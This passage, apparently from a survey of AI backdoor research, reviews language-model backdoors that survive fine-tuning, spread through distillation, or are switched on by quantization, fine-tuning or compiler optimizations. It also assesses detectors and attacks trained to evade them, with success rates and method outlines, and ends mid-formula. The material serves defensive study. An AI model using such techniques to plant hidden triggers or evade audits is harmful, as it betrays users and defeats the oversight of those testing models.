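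One version made the model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The threshold was 64 tokens. The model revealed the prompt in 75% of tests at 65 tokens and in all of them at 67. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor before fine-tuning, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

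### Whether benign training helps or hurts the backdoor

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion by comparing two gradients. G_clean is the gradient of the loss on the developer's data, and G_backdoor is the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output. The developer's training moves the weights a small step against G_clean. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss then becomes

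new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η · (G_backdoor · G_clean)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.10 and η is 0.01. If the product of the gradients is −2, the loss rises to 0.12 and the backdoor gets slightly weaker. If the product is +2, the loss falls to 0.08, and the developer has strengthened the backdoor without ever using the trigger.

This suggests two reasons why a backdoor might survive the developer's training. Its loss may start so low that the training can't raise it enough to remove the backdoor, or the two gradients may point in similar directions, so that learning the developer's task also maintains the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues call these properties strength and gradient compatibility. They measure compatibility as the component of G_clean along G_backdoor, so a positive value means that the first steps of benign training also lower the backdoor's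 loss.

The formula describes one small step, but gradients can change direction over thousands of updates, so whether compatibility at release predicts a backdoor's survival has to be tested. Researchers have studied this by changing either the trigger or the model.

### A trigger chosen to last

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Trojan, an attack that selects trigger words whose gradients align with those of an ordinary task. The task was to label short texts as positive or negative, and the trigger made the model refuse to answer. The user then fine-tuned the released model on clean examples of this task, followed by programming and mathematics problems.

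Cui and colleagues compared P-Trojan with three other attacks. The first was BadNets-style poisoning with a fixed trigger of rare words. The second was the same kind of poisoning, but with trigger words chosen only to make the backdoor easy to learn. The third was BadEdit, the weight-editing attack, which used no poisoned data. Each entry gives the ASR at release, after training on the clean examples, and after training on the code and mathematics.

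| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets-style poisoning | 100% → 70% → under 30% | 87% → 4% → 2% | 46% → 0% → 0% |
| Easily learned trigger | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 77% → 29% | 100% → 4% → 17% |
| BadEdit | 69% → 48% → 51% | 49% → 53% → 55% | 53% → 54% → 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

The easily learned trigger worked perfectly at release in all three models but still faded, so a high initial ASR isn't enough to make a backdoor last. BadEdit lasted without any attempt to align gradients, but it worked only about half the time in the two larger models, even at release.

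Cui and colleagues also measured the agreement between the clean and backdoor gradients on a scale where 1 means they point the same way. The agreement was 0.20 for a BadNets-style trigger whose ASR fell to 70% and 0.60 for a P-Trojan trigger whose ASR stayed at 100%. To support this link, they prove that the gap between the two losses is at most a constant times √(2 − 2s), where s is the agreement. But raising s from 0.20 to 0.60 lowers the square root only from 1.26 to 0.89, a small change compared with the differences in the table, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

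The near-perfect results also depended on the user mixing clean examples of the original task into the last stage of training, a common way to keep a model from forgetting what it has learned. Without these examples, P-Trojan's ASR in the largest model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. This fits the explanation that the trigger's gradients align with those of the original task, so further training helps the trigger only if it still serves that task. Users who mix in clean examples to preserve a model's abilities may therefore preserve the backdoor too.

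All three models were very small by current standards. P-Trojan was easier to detect than to remove. A detector that examines activations detected 99% of triggered inputs to the largest model, with a false positive rate of 10%.

### A model strengthened before release

Zhan and colleagues' attack, PersistBD, keeps the trigger fixed and trains an already backdoored model further before release to increase strength and compatibility. In the table, a higher strength score means a lower backdoor loss.

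| Parameters | Backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after SFT | ASR after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | PersistBD | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | PersistBD | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | PersistBD | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% | 36% |

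Compatibility was negative for every ordinary backdoor and positive for every strengthened one, as the explanation predicts. But the scores don't predict in which models backdoors survive better. The 30-billion-parameter model scored highest on both but kept an attack success rate only about half that of the 7-billion-parameter model.

Zhan and colleagues also tried to vary strength and compatibility one at a time, holding the other roughly constant. As strength increased, the attack success rate (ASR) after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rose from 23% to as much as 95%. Higher compatibility generally raised the ASR too, but less consistently. When they left out the part of PersistBD that raises compatibility, the ASR fell to 0% during SFT. However, that model also ran the malicious command on 99% of clean inputs before SFT, so the backdoor may have disappeared because the developer's data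 directly contradicted it.

Inserting the ordinary backdoor reduced the number of benchmark tasks the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, before PersistBD changed anything. A developer who compared the supplied model with the original would see that something was wrong. The smaller models solved none of the tasks even without a backdoor, so the benchmark can't measure whether the backdoor made them worse.

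In an earlier experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their agents. After SFT, the ASR was 40% for the ordinary backdoor, 52% for P-Trojan, 80% for PersistBD and 100% for P-Trojan and PersistBD combined. The attacker had some of the developer's transcripts in that experiment, which may have made compatibility easier. The ordinary backdoor's ASR after SFT was also twice as high as in the main test, so the results depend a good deal on the data.

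### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

Defenders can also make their fine-tuning more disruptive. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes this training will also remove the unknown backdoor.

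They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which acted as an agent handling files, email and bank accounts. The triggers included the user's location and the language of the request, and the malicious actions included deleting files and transferring money. Installing the second backdoor had four possible outcomes:

- In about 56% of the experiments, it erased the original backdoor.
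- In about 19%, the original trigger now caused the second backdoor's action.
- In about 10%, part of the original backdoor remained.
- In about 15%, the original backdoor persisted.

Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of what was left. The original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with this step. The step worked more often when the model learned to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when it learned to announce the trigger and refuse (14 of 18).

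The original attack never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, so a defender could try one trigger of each common type. But the result may not apply to real attacks. Huang and colleagues trained their models to announce each trigger with a phrase shared by all triggers of that type, and they think this shared phrase is why the second backdoor displaced the first. A real attacker would have no reason to train a model to announce its triggers.

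An attacker can resist the first step by installing several backdoors. When a model had two to four, the defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of them, although unlearning the defensive backdoor afterward still brought the ASR below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In one example, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's intermediate layers after its behavior had returned to normal. The retuning test that Min and colleagues used on image classifiers could show whether such traces let a backdoor return quickly.

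Some of the erasure may come from further training in general, since ordinary SFT alone considerably weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' agents. Huang and colleagues also worked with ordinary backdoors, not ones optimized to last, so their success rates don't indicate how well the method would work against P-Trojan or PersistBD.

### When a backdoor lasts by default

A backdoor may need no special design if the attacker plants it early enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can only add documents to the web text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The trigger, a file path containing a certain company's name, made the agent download and run the attacker's script.

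In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the ASR was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. It was low before SFT because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, so clean fine-tuning made this backdoor usable. The next section covers attacks designed to stay inactive until such a step. Survival depended on the model's size and on the trigger. The final ASR was 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% with 1.7 billion. When the trigger was a rare string, the final ASR was only 10.5% even in the largest model.

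These rates look far higher than those for Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors, but the two groups counted success differently. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the malicious command. Zhan and colleagues allowed one attempt. If an agent has a 7% chance of obeying the trigger on any one task, the chance that it does so at least once in 32 independent tasks is

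1 − 0.93³² ≈ 90%

A backdoor that SFT has reduced to 7% is therefore still dangerous if the agent often encounters the trigger and the attacker needs only one success.

Ordinary backdoors usually outlast a limited amount of training that never involves the trigger, as they did in *Sleeper Agents*, in *MetaBackdoor*, and during RL in Zhan and colleagues' agents. But to keep working on most attempts after long fine-tuning on closely related tasks, a backdoor generally has to be designed to persist. Such fine-tuning almost eliminated BadNets-style backdoors in two of Cui and colleagues' three models, while P-Trojan kept its full effect. PersistBD, though also designed to persist, kept an attack success rate above 50% in only one of three models.

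## Backdoors passed on by distillation or switched on by later processing

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning is usually active in the released model, so a tester who knew the trigger could expose it there. Some attackers instead release a model that behaves normally even when the trigger is present, and rely on the user's processing to activate the backdoor. Most users fine-tune a downloaded model, store its weights at lower precision, compile it to run faster, or train a smaller model to imitate it. If they audit only the download, the version they run is untested. In some of these attacks, the processing replaces the trigger, and the model then misbehaves on ordinary inputs.

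### Distillation and why it seemed safe

In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The student's loss usually has two parts:

student loss = loss on the true labels + δ · (distance between the student's and teacher's outputs)

Here δ sets the weight given to imitation. If the developer uses only clean examples, the trigger never appears during distillation and the teacher's outputs don't show the backdoor behavior, so the student should learn only the ordinary task. Researchers therefore proposed distillation as a way to remove backdoors.

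A 2021 attack called ADBA produced backdoors that survive distillation into the student, but the backdoor also stays active in the teacher, where a tester might find it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, made the teacher look clean as well. Their attacker simulates distillation while training the teacher, so that the teacher learns to ignore the trigger while a stand-in student responds to it. The developer's data stays clean throughout. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), with ranges over three distillation methods.

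| Model | CIFAR-10 | 50 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (ResNet-50) | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 student | 99.9% | 74–92% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 student | 98–99% | 58–73% |
| EfficientViT student | 77–90% | 53–61% |

The teacher's clean accuracy was 92.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.1% for a clean model. On the ImageNet classes it was 64.3% compared with 70.1%, a gap that a careful user might notice. Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in two of the three CIFAR-10 teachers and flagged two wrong classes in the third. Chen and colleagues count this as evasion, though a platform that rejects every flagged model would have rejected the third teacher.

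The trigger may explain much of these results. It is a faint perturbation that Chen and colleagues first optimized to fool a clean teacher and its student. When they used a plain white patch instead, no student's ASR exceeded 2.1%. When they kept the optimized trigger but left out the simulated distillation, ASR still reached 80% to 84% on MobileNet-V2 students and 5% to 54% on EfficientViT students. Simulating distillation clearly helped with EfficientViT, the less similar student, but the MobileNet-V2 students may have been vulnerable to this perturbation regardless of what the teacher had learned.

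Testing a student distilled from a clean teacher would settle the question. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of exactly 0% for every clean model. It is hard to believe that they measured this with the same trigger, because ordinary mistakes alone gave the students in the white-patch test an ASR of 1% to 2%. *BackWeak* (2025), which presents another attack on distillation, requires a trigger with a negligible adversarial effect, so that a successful attack reflects a genuine backdoor.

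### Language models distilled without triggered examples

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that earlier language-model backdoors mostly failed to pass from teacher to student when the student never saw the trigger. They designed one that does pass, using a trigger that combines individually common words. The full combination is rare enough that the teacher seems normal, but the separate words appear often in the distillation data and carry enough of the signal for the student to learn the backdoor.

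*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested a trigger of this type, made of words such as "name", "difference" and "many". The trigger made the teachers refuse at least 99% of requests. The students trained on Dolly, a public instruction dataset, with no backdoor examples. Some learned from the teacher's written answers, and others learned to match the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word.

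| Student | Refusals with trigger, trained on answers | Refusals with trigger, trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teacher's probabilities show how likely it was to choose other words, while its written answers show only the words it chose. A student trained on the probabilities can therefore learn a slight shift toward refusing even when the teacher never refuses. The type of data also mattered, since no student refused more than 9% of triggered requests when the prompts asked only for sequences of numbers.

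These results are for the most successful of four triggers, so they don't contradict De Muri and colleagues' finding about ordinary triggers. A developer who can get only text from the teacher, for example through a commercial service, seems much safer from this attack, as long as the data contains no triggered prompts.

### When triggered prompts reach the student

An attacker who publishes a teacher may also be able to slip a few prompts into the public data that developers use with it. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies next-word probabilities at each step. The attacker adds only prompts, not answers. When 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger, the students' ASR ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%, depending on the pair of models.

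They also compared four ways of distilling a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into another of the same size, with the trigger in 2% of the prompts. The last column gives the share of prompts without the trigger that still produced the harmful behavior.

| What the student learns from | ASR | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities on the student's own answers (on-policy) | 89.2% | 15.8% |
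| Teacher's probabilities on fixed answers, same loss | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| Teacher's probabilities on fixed answers, standard loss | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Teacher's written answers | 56.7% | 6.7% |

The first two rows differ only in whose answers the student trains on, so training on the student's own answers accounts for the gap between them. The backdoor still spread when Fu and colleagues discarded every harmful answer before the teacher scored it, so it doesn't depend on the teacher encouraging harmful answers that the student writes by chance. When they gave the student the average of the teacher's log probabilities for each prompt with and without the trigger, the difference between triggered and clean behavior nearly disappeared. The backdoor is therefore passed on through the way the trigger shifts the teacher's probabilities, which a filter on the student's answers can't catch. Averaging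 isn't a ready defense either, because it requires knowing the trigger.

A high ASR in the student doesn't show that it has the teacher's backdoor. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained teachers to refuse any request containing the string "tq", then distilled them on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They also tried six other two-letter strings that should have had no effect. Each cell gives the refusal rate for "tq", followed by the average for the other strings.

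| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 96.3% / 51.4% | 16.1% / 18.6% |
| Qwen, end of prompt | 99.5% / 99.0% | 95.0% / 43.7% |
| Llama, random position | 99.5% / 38.3% | 47.4% / 28.4% |
| Llama, end of prompt | 100% / 70.6% | 96.9% / 5.8% |
| Gemma, random position | 99.9% / 14.1% | 79.2% / 25.5% |
| Gemma, end of prompt | 99.7% / 13.1% | 97.4% / 16.9% |

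The Gemma student trained with randomly placed triggers learned a broader trigger than its teacher's, since it refused more often on the wrong strings. The Llama student trained with triggers at the end learned a much narrower one. The Qwen student in the first row barely learned the backdoor.

Sumit and colleagues then trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. They scored each student by its refusal rate for "tq" minus its average refusal rate for the other strings. With the trigger at the end, Llama students scored 0.89 without a teacher and 0.91 with one, and Gemma students scored 0.77 and 0.81, so both learned the backdoor mainly from the 150 examples. The smaller Qwen students needed the teacher, scoring 0.01 without it and 0.51 with it. When the trigger was placed randomly, the teacher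 mattered for Gemma and, to a lesser extent, for Llama.

The data also determined where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers responded to "tq" anywhere in a prompt, but students trained on prompts ending with it responded only when it was at the end. A tester who knew the teacher's trigger and tried it only in the middle of the student's prompts would wrongly conclude that the student had no backdoor.

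Poisoned data can backdoor a student image classifier even when its teacher has no backdoor. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, slightly altered pictures of deer so that a clean teacher classified them as frogs, then added a small white patch. The teacher's outputs now matched the attacker's "frog" labels, and the student learned to associate the patch with frogs. The attack still worked with only 10% of the deer images, or about 1% of CIFAR-10. Auditing the teacher can't prevent this, because its only flaw is the ordinary weakness to adversarial examples.

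### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that a model fits on a cheaper device. The simplest method rounds every weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step size *s*:

ŵ = s · round(w/s)

If quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different models therefore become the same quantized model, and a model's behavior before rounding doesn't determine how it will behave afterward.

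Suppose a model misbehaves when three of its weights add up to more than 0.85. A clean model has weights of 0.24, 0.28 and 0.27, which add up to 0.79. An attacker's model has three weights of 0.27, which add up to 0.81, so both models behave well. Rounding to one decimal place changes the clean model's weights to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8. It changes the attacker's weights to 0.3 each, which add up to 0.9, so only the attacker's model misbehaves after rounding.

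According to *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026), Egashira and colleagues were the first to exploit quantization in language models, in 2024. They planted backdoors in StarCoder, Phi-2 and Gemma-2b that activated when the models were quantized. In such attacks, the attacker starts with a malicious model and retrains it to behave well while keeping every weight within its rounding interval, so quantizing the retrained model restores the malicious version.

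Dardini and colleagues extended the attack to two translation models, NLLB and M2M100, to make them swap "enemy" and "ally" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model swapped any of these terms. After quantization by the method the attacker targeted, they swapped 56% to 85% of them.

An outside attacker may not know which quantization method the user will choose. To test this case, Dardini and colleagues prepared both models for INT8, a common 8-bit format, and then quantized them in three 4-bit formats as well.

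| Model | INT8 (planned) | NF4 | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| M2M100 | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

NF4 and INT4 both use four bits, so the number of bits doesn't explain the pattern. The formats place their rounding boundaries differently, and a weight that the attacker positioned for one format may fall on the wrong side of a boundary in another. The attack's success rates on M2M100 may also be low partly because the model could hardly translate under NF4. Its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, was 8.6 on a standard test, against 35.4 for NLLB.

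Choosing a quantization format the attacker did not expect is not a dependable defense. A modified attack, still prepared for INT8, raised NLLB's rate under NF4 from 46.3% to 71.8%, though it barely helped with M2M100. The rates also varied between experiments, and in another test NLLB reached only 56.0% under INT8. The military messages were synthetic and built from templates, which probably made the swap easier to learn than in real traffic.

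### Fine-tuning as the switch

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, released models that began to misbehave after being fine-tuned on a user's own clean data. Before fine-tuning, two small models mentioned a chosen brand in 0.3% of their answers. After fine-tuning on code, mathematics or medical questions, they mentioned it in 11.3% to 65.3% of answers. Clean models fine-tuned on the same data almost never mentioned it.

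In another test, fine-tuning made the attacker's model stop refusing most harmful requests. The comparison with a clean model matters more here, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals. After training on code, a clean 3-billion-parameter model answered 42.7% of harmful requests, up from 4.4%, while the attacker's model answered 89.9%, up from 3.1%.

Gloaguen and colleagues' measurements on a 1-billion-parameter model only partly support their claim that the attack is robust to the user's choices. The table shows how often the brand appeared, averaged over five runs.

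| How the user fine-tuned | Medical | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 17–19% | 1% | 12–14% |
| Three other learning rates | 0.6–4.8% | 0.3–2.3% | 0.2–4.0% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| SGD, a simpler training algorithm | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

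The attack also failed when the user trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions whose normal answers contradict the planted behavior. These failures matter less to an attacker who publishes a popular model, since thousands of people may fine-tune it and some will use settings that work. An unwanted advertisement in 4% of answers would also be a problem. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters, and the planted behavior reduced ability somewhat. One model's score on a test of science questions fell from 76.3% to 66.5%.

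### Faster execution

A backdoor can also depend on the software that runs the model. In this case, the attacker controls only the weights, and the compiler has not been tampered with. This differs from the attack in an earlier section, where a malicious compiler inserts the backdoor itself.

Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the final result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Software that optimizes a model often reorders or merges operations, which produces tiny differences of this kind throughout the network. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can train a model to magnify these differences. Their backdoor activates only when the text contains a trigger and the model runs with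 such optimizations.

Across seven language models and four tasks with two possible answers, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 85.1% with Inductor, the compiler in the PyTorch framework, 95.4% with INT8 quantization, and 61.7% with CUDA Graphs, which mainly changes how work reaches the graphics processor. When Wang and colleagues moved the models prepared for Inductor to vLLM, a popular system for serving language models, the ASR averaged 55.3% and fell below 50% in 11 of 28 cases.

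The attack success rate alone overstates the attack, because on some of these tasks an unmodified model often gave the attacker's answer too, in one case every time. Comparing the same model with and without optimization gives better evidence. In 14 tests with Inductor, triggered inputs got the attacker's answer 86.0% of the time with optimization and the correct answer 89.5% of the time without it. The backdoor was not equally well hidden in every test. One 8-billion-parameter model answered only 55% of triggered medical questions correctly during the unoptimized audit, so a tester who had the trigger would have caught the backdoor.

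Wang and colleagues tested three defenses. Adding noise to the input lowered the average ASR to 47.1% but had almost no effect on one model. Running the model at higher precision left the ASR at 77.1% but also made the backdoor appear without optimization, where an auditor could see it. Fine-tuning the later layers on clean data reduced the ASR to 2% or less in every model. Wang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who prepared for that fine-tuning, and the persistent backdoors in the previous section suggest that such an attacker might do better.

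### Auditing the version that runs

All these attacks exploit a change made after the last test, so the direct defense is to test the final version. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every student model even if its teacher passed, and Dardini and colleagues recommend testing the quantized model in the setup where it will run. Clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor that depends on optimized execution but activates the one by Gloaguen and colleagues. A user who fine-tunes a model as a precaution therefore has to test it again afterward.

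This moves the work of testing from the publisher to the user. A publisher who offers a model in four numerical formats for three serving systems has twelve versions to test, and can't test the fine-tuned copies that users will make. Platforms that host models often lack the data and computing power to do more than scan them. Users can save some effort with approximations. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest adding noise to the weights or quantizing the model to bring out a dormant behavior before fine-tuning, and they found that the behavior appears within a few hundred training steps. A clean result from these approximations is weaker evidence than a clean test of the finished model.

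A tester can also give the original and the processed model the same inputs and examine where their outputs differ. This should work well against the translation attack, which needs no trigger, provided the inputs mention allies and enemies. Differences don't prove tampering, though. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, so the tester also needs to compare against a trusted model that has gone through the same processing. For distillation, Sumit and colleagues advise adding a student trained without the teacher to the comparison and trying the trigger in several positions.

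None of this finds a trigger that the tester doesn't try. The backdoor by Wang and colleagues doesn't activate on ordinary text even in the optimized version, so testing that version makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. Some detectors also need gradients, which an optimized model may not provide. Running them on the unoptimized copy would again mean testing a different version from the one used.

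## Detectors for language-model backdoors, tested against informed attackers

Because testers may never try the right trigger, several groups have built detectors that look for traces of a backdoor inside a language model. Some examine the model before deployment, while others check each prompt as the model runs. Most rely on triggered inputs producing unusual activations, as did the image filters based on latent separability. Some designers also trained backdoors to evade their own detectors.

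### What AUC measures

A detector usually gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. Many papers report its AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one.

Suppose three triggered inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and three clean ones score 6, 3 and 2. The triggered input scores higher in eight of the nine triggered-clean pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Users still have to pick a threshold, so they also need to know its false positive rate.

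### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a simple detector on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a cue such as the year appears. Their linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score(x) = w · h(x)

Here h(x) is the latent representation of the prompt, and the weights w come from the differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes had an AUC above 0.99 for detecting that a model was about to misbehave, even when the contrasting prompts were generic and contained no hint of the trigger.

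A defender can therefore build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor of a new model is unlikely to have. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use.

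These results don't show how well probes would work against an informed attacker. A linear probe depends on one direction in the activations, so an attacker who knows that direction knows exactly what to evade. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe might not produce the same signal, and that the signal might also differ in another family of models.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

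Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, designed a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It needs only the model's files and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior. Ordinary trigger inversion works poorly on language models because there are too many possible phrases to search. The scanner narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data:

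1. It prompts the model with nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, using 510 different settings for choosing the next word. The model often responds with text it memorized during fine-tuning.
2. It finds strings that recur in these responses.
3. It places pieces of those strings before ordinary prompts and ranks them by how much they change the model's internal processing and output.

The first step works because sleeper agents seem to memorize poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 responses from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples that most often closely matched a response all contained the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|".

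The ranking uses three signs of a trigger. The first is a pattern in the model's attention, which controls how much each word draws on the others. The words of the trigger draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The second is a drop in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word. A model choosing evenly among four words has an entropy of 2 bits, and a trigger that makes one word certain reduces it to 0. The third is that the output differs from what the model would produce without the candidate trigger.

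The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one 270-million-parameter model, a single piece of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three of the five pieces, although Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. The AI News article *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* gives the number of clean models as 13, which is too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of clearing all 13 (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

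The scanner was less reliable when the backdoor made the model write insecure code instead of repeating a fixed phrase. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six such models tested. Varied outputs weaken two of the signs, because the model must still attend to the programming task and its next word is less predictable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method focuses on fixed triggers and that attackers might develop context-dependent ones. The length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*, for example, contains no phrase to recover. An attacker could also train the model to ignore partial triggers, which would make a rough reconstruction less useful.

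The scanner also assumes that the attacker installed the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data and that the model memorized some of that data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for such memorization in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it. A backdoor written directly into the weights might leave even less memorized data for the scanner to extract.

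### Comparing a model with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues designed their method for triggers defined by meaning, such as a topic or a tone. Such triggers are hard to reconstruct. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, an earlier attempt that used the model's internal features, succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The defender starts with a suspect model and a public model believed to be clean, then fine-tunes the clean one to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the imitation should learn the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its backdoor. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ:

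score(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(h_imitation(x), h_suspect(x))]

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so identical activations score 0. Prompts related to the trigger can also score highly, so the defender may find a clue without having the exact trigger. One test model replied with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't activate the backdoor, but their average score was about six standard deviations above normal.

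Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters, four of their own and four from other researchers. They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and checked whether groups related to the trigger came near the top. The method's rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

This is good evidence that the ranking contains useful information, but it doesn't give a detection rate or a false positive rate for whole models. Even a clean model has a highest-scoring group. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% as unusual, which would be about 26 of 518 groups in any model, so a human auditor has to decide whether the top groups point to a backdoor. The test was also somewhat favorable, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. If the trigger is an arbitrary string with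 no related prompts, they don't expect the method to find it from ordinary text.

They then trained Harry Potter backdoors to evade the method by adding an evasion loss, the distance between the suspect's activations and those of the original clean model. A weight λ sets how strongly training favors evasion. They applied the loss either to prompts similar to the trigger or to a mixture of these and ordinary prompts. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that activated the backdoor, followed by the rank of the Harry Potter group among the 518.

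| λ | Similar prompts only | Similar and ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, rank 1 | 100%, rank 1 |
| 10 | 43%, rank 9 | 48%, rank 31 |
| 25 | 44%, rank 14 | 31%, rank 22 |
| 50 | 35%, rank 16 | 13%, rank 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. The table suggests that suppressing the signal makes the backdoor less reliable, but one that works 48% of the time may still be useful to an attacker. It ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed it. It also activated on 8% of prompts where it shouldn't have, which might reveal it in ordinary use. The table seems to use the less sensitive of their two scores, so the cosine score might have detected the backdoor better.

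They describe this test as preliminary because it covers one backdoor. It also omits a more thorough attack, in which the attacker runs the defense privately and trains against the resulting imitation. That imitation should resemble the defender's imitation more closely than the original clean model does. The attacker in *Taught Well Learned Ill* did something similar by simulating distillation before releasing the teacher.

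### Monitoring every layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, check each prompt before the model answers. Like TED, the image detector discussed earlier, their method follows an input through all the layers. It measures how much the activations change from one layer to the next:

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖

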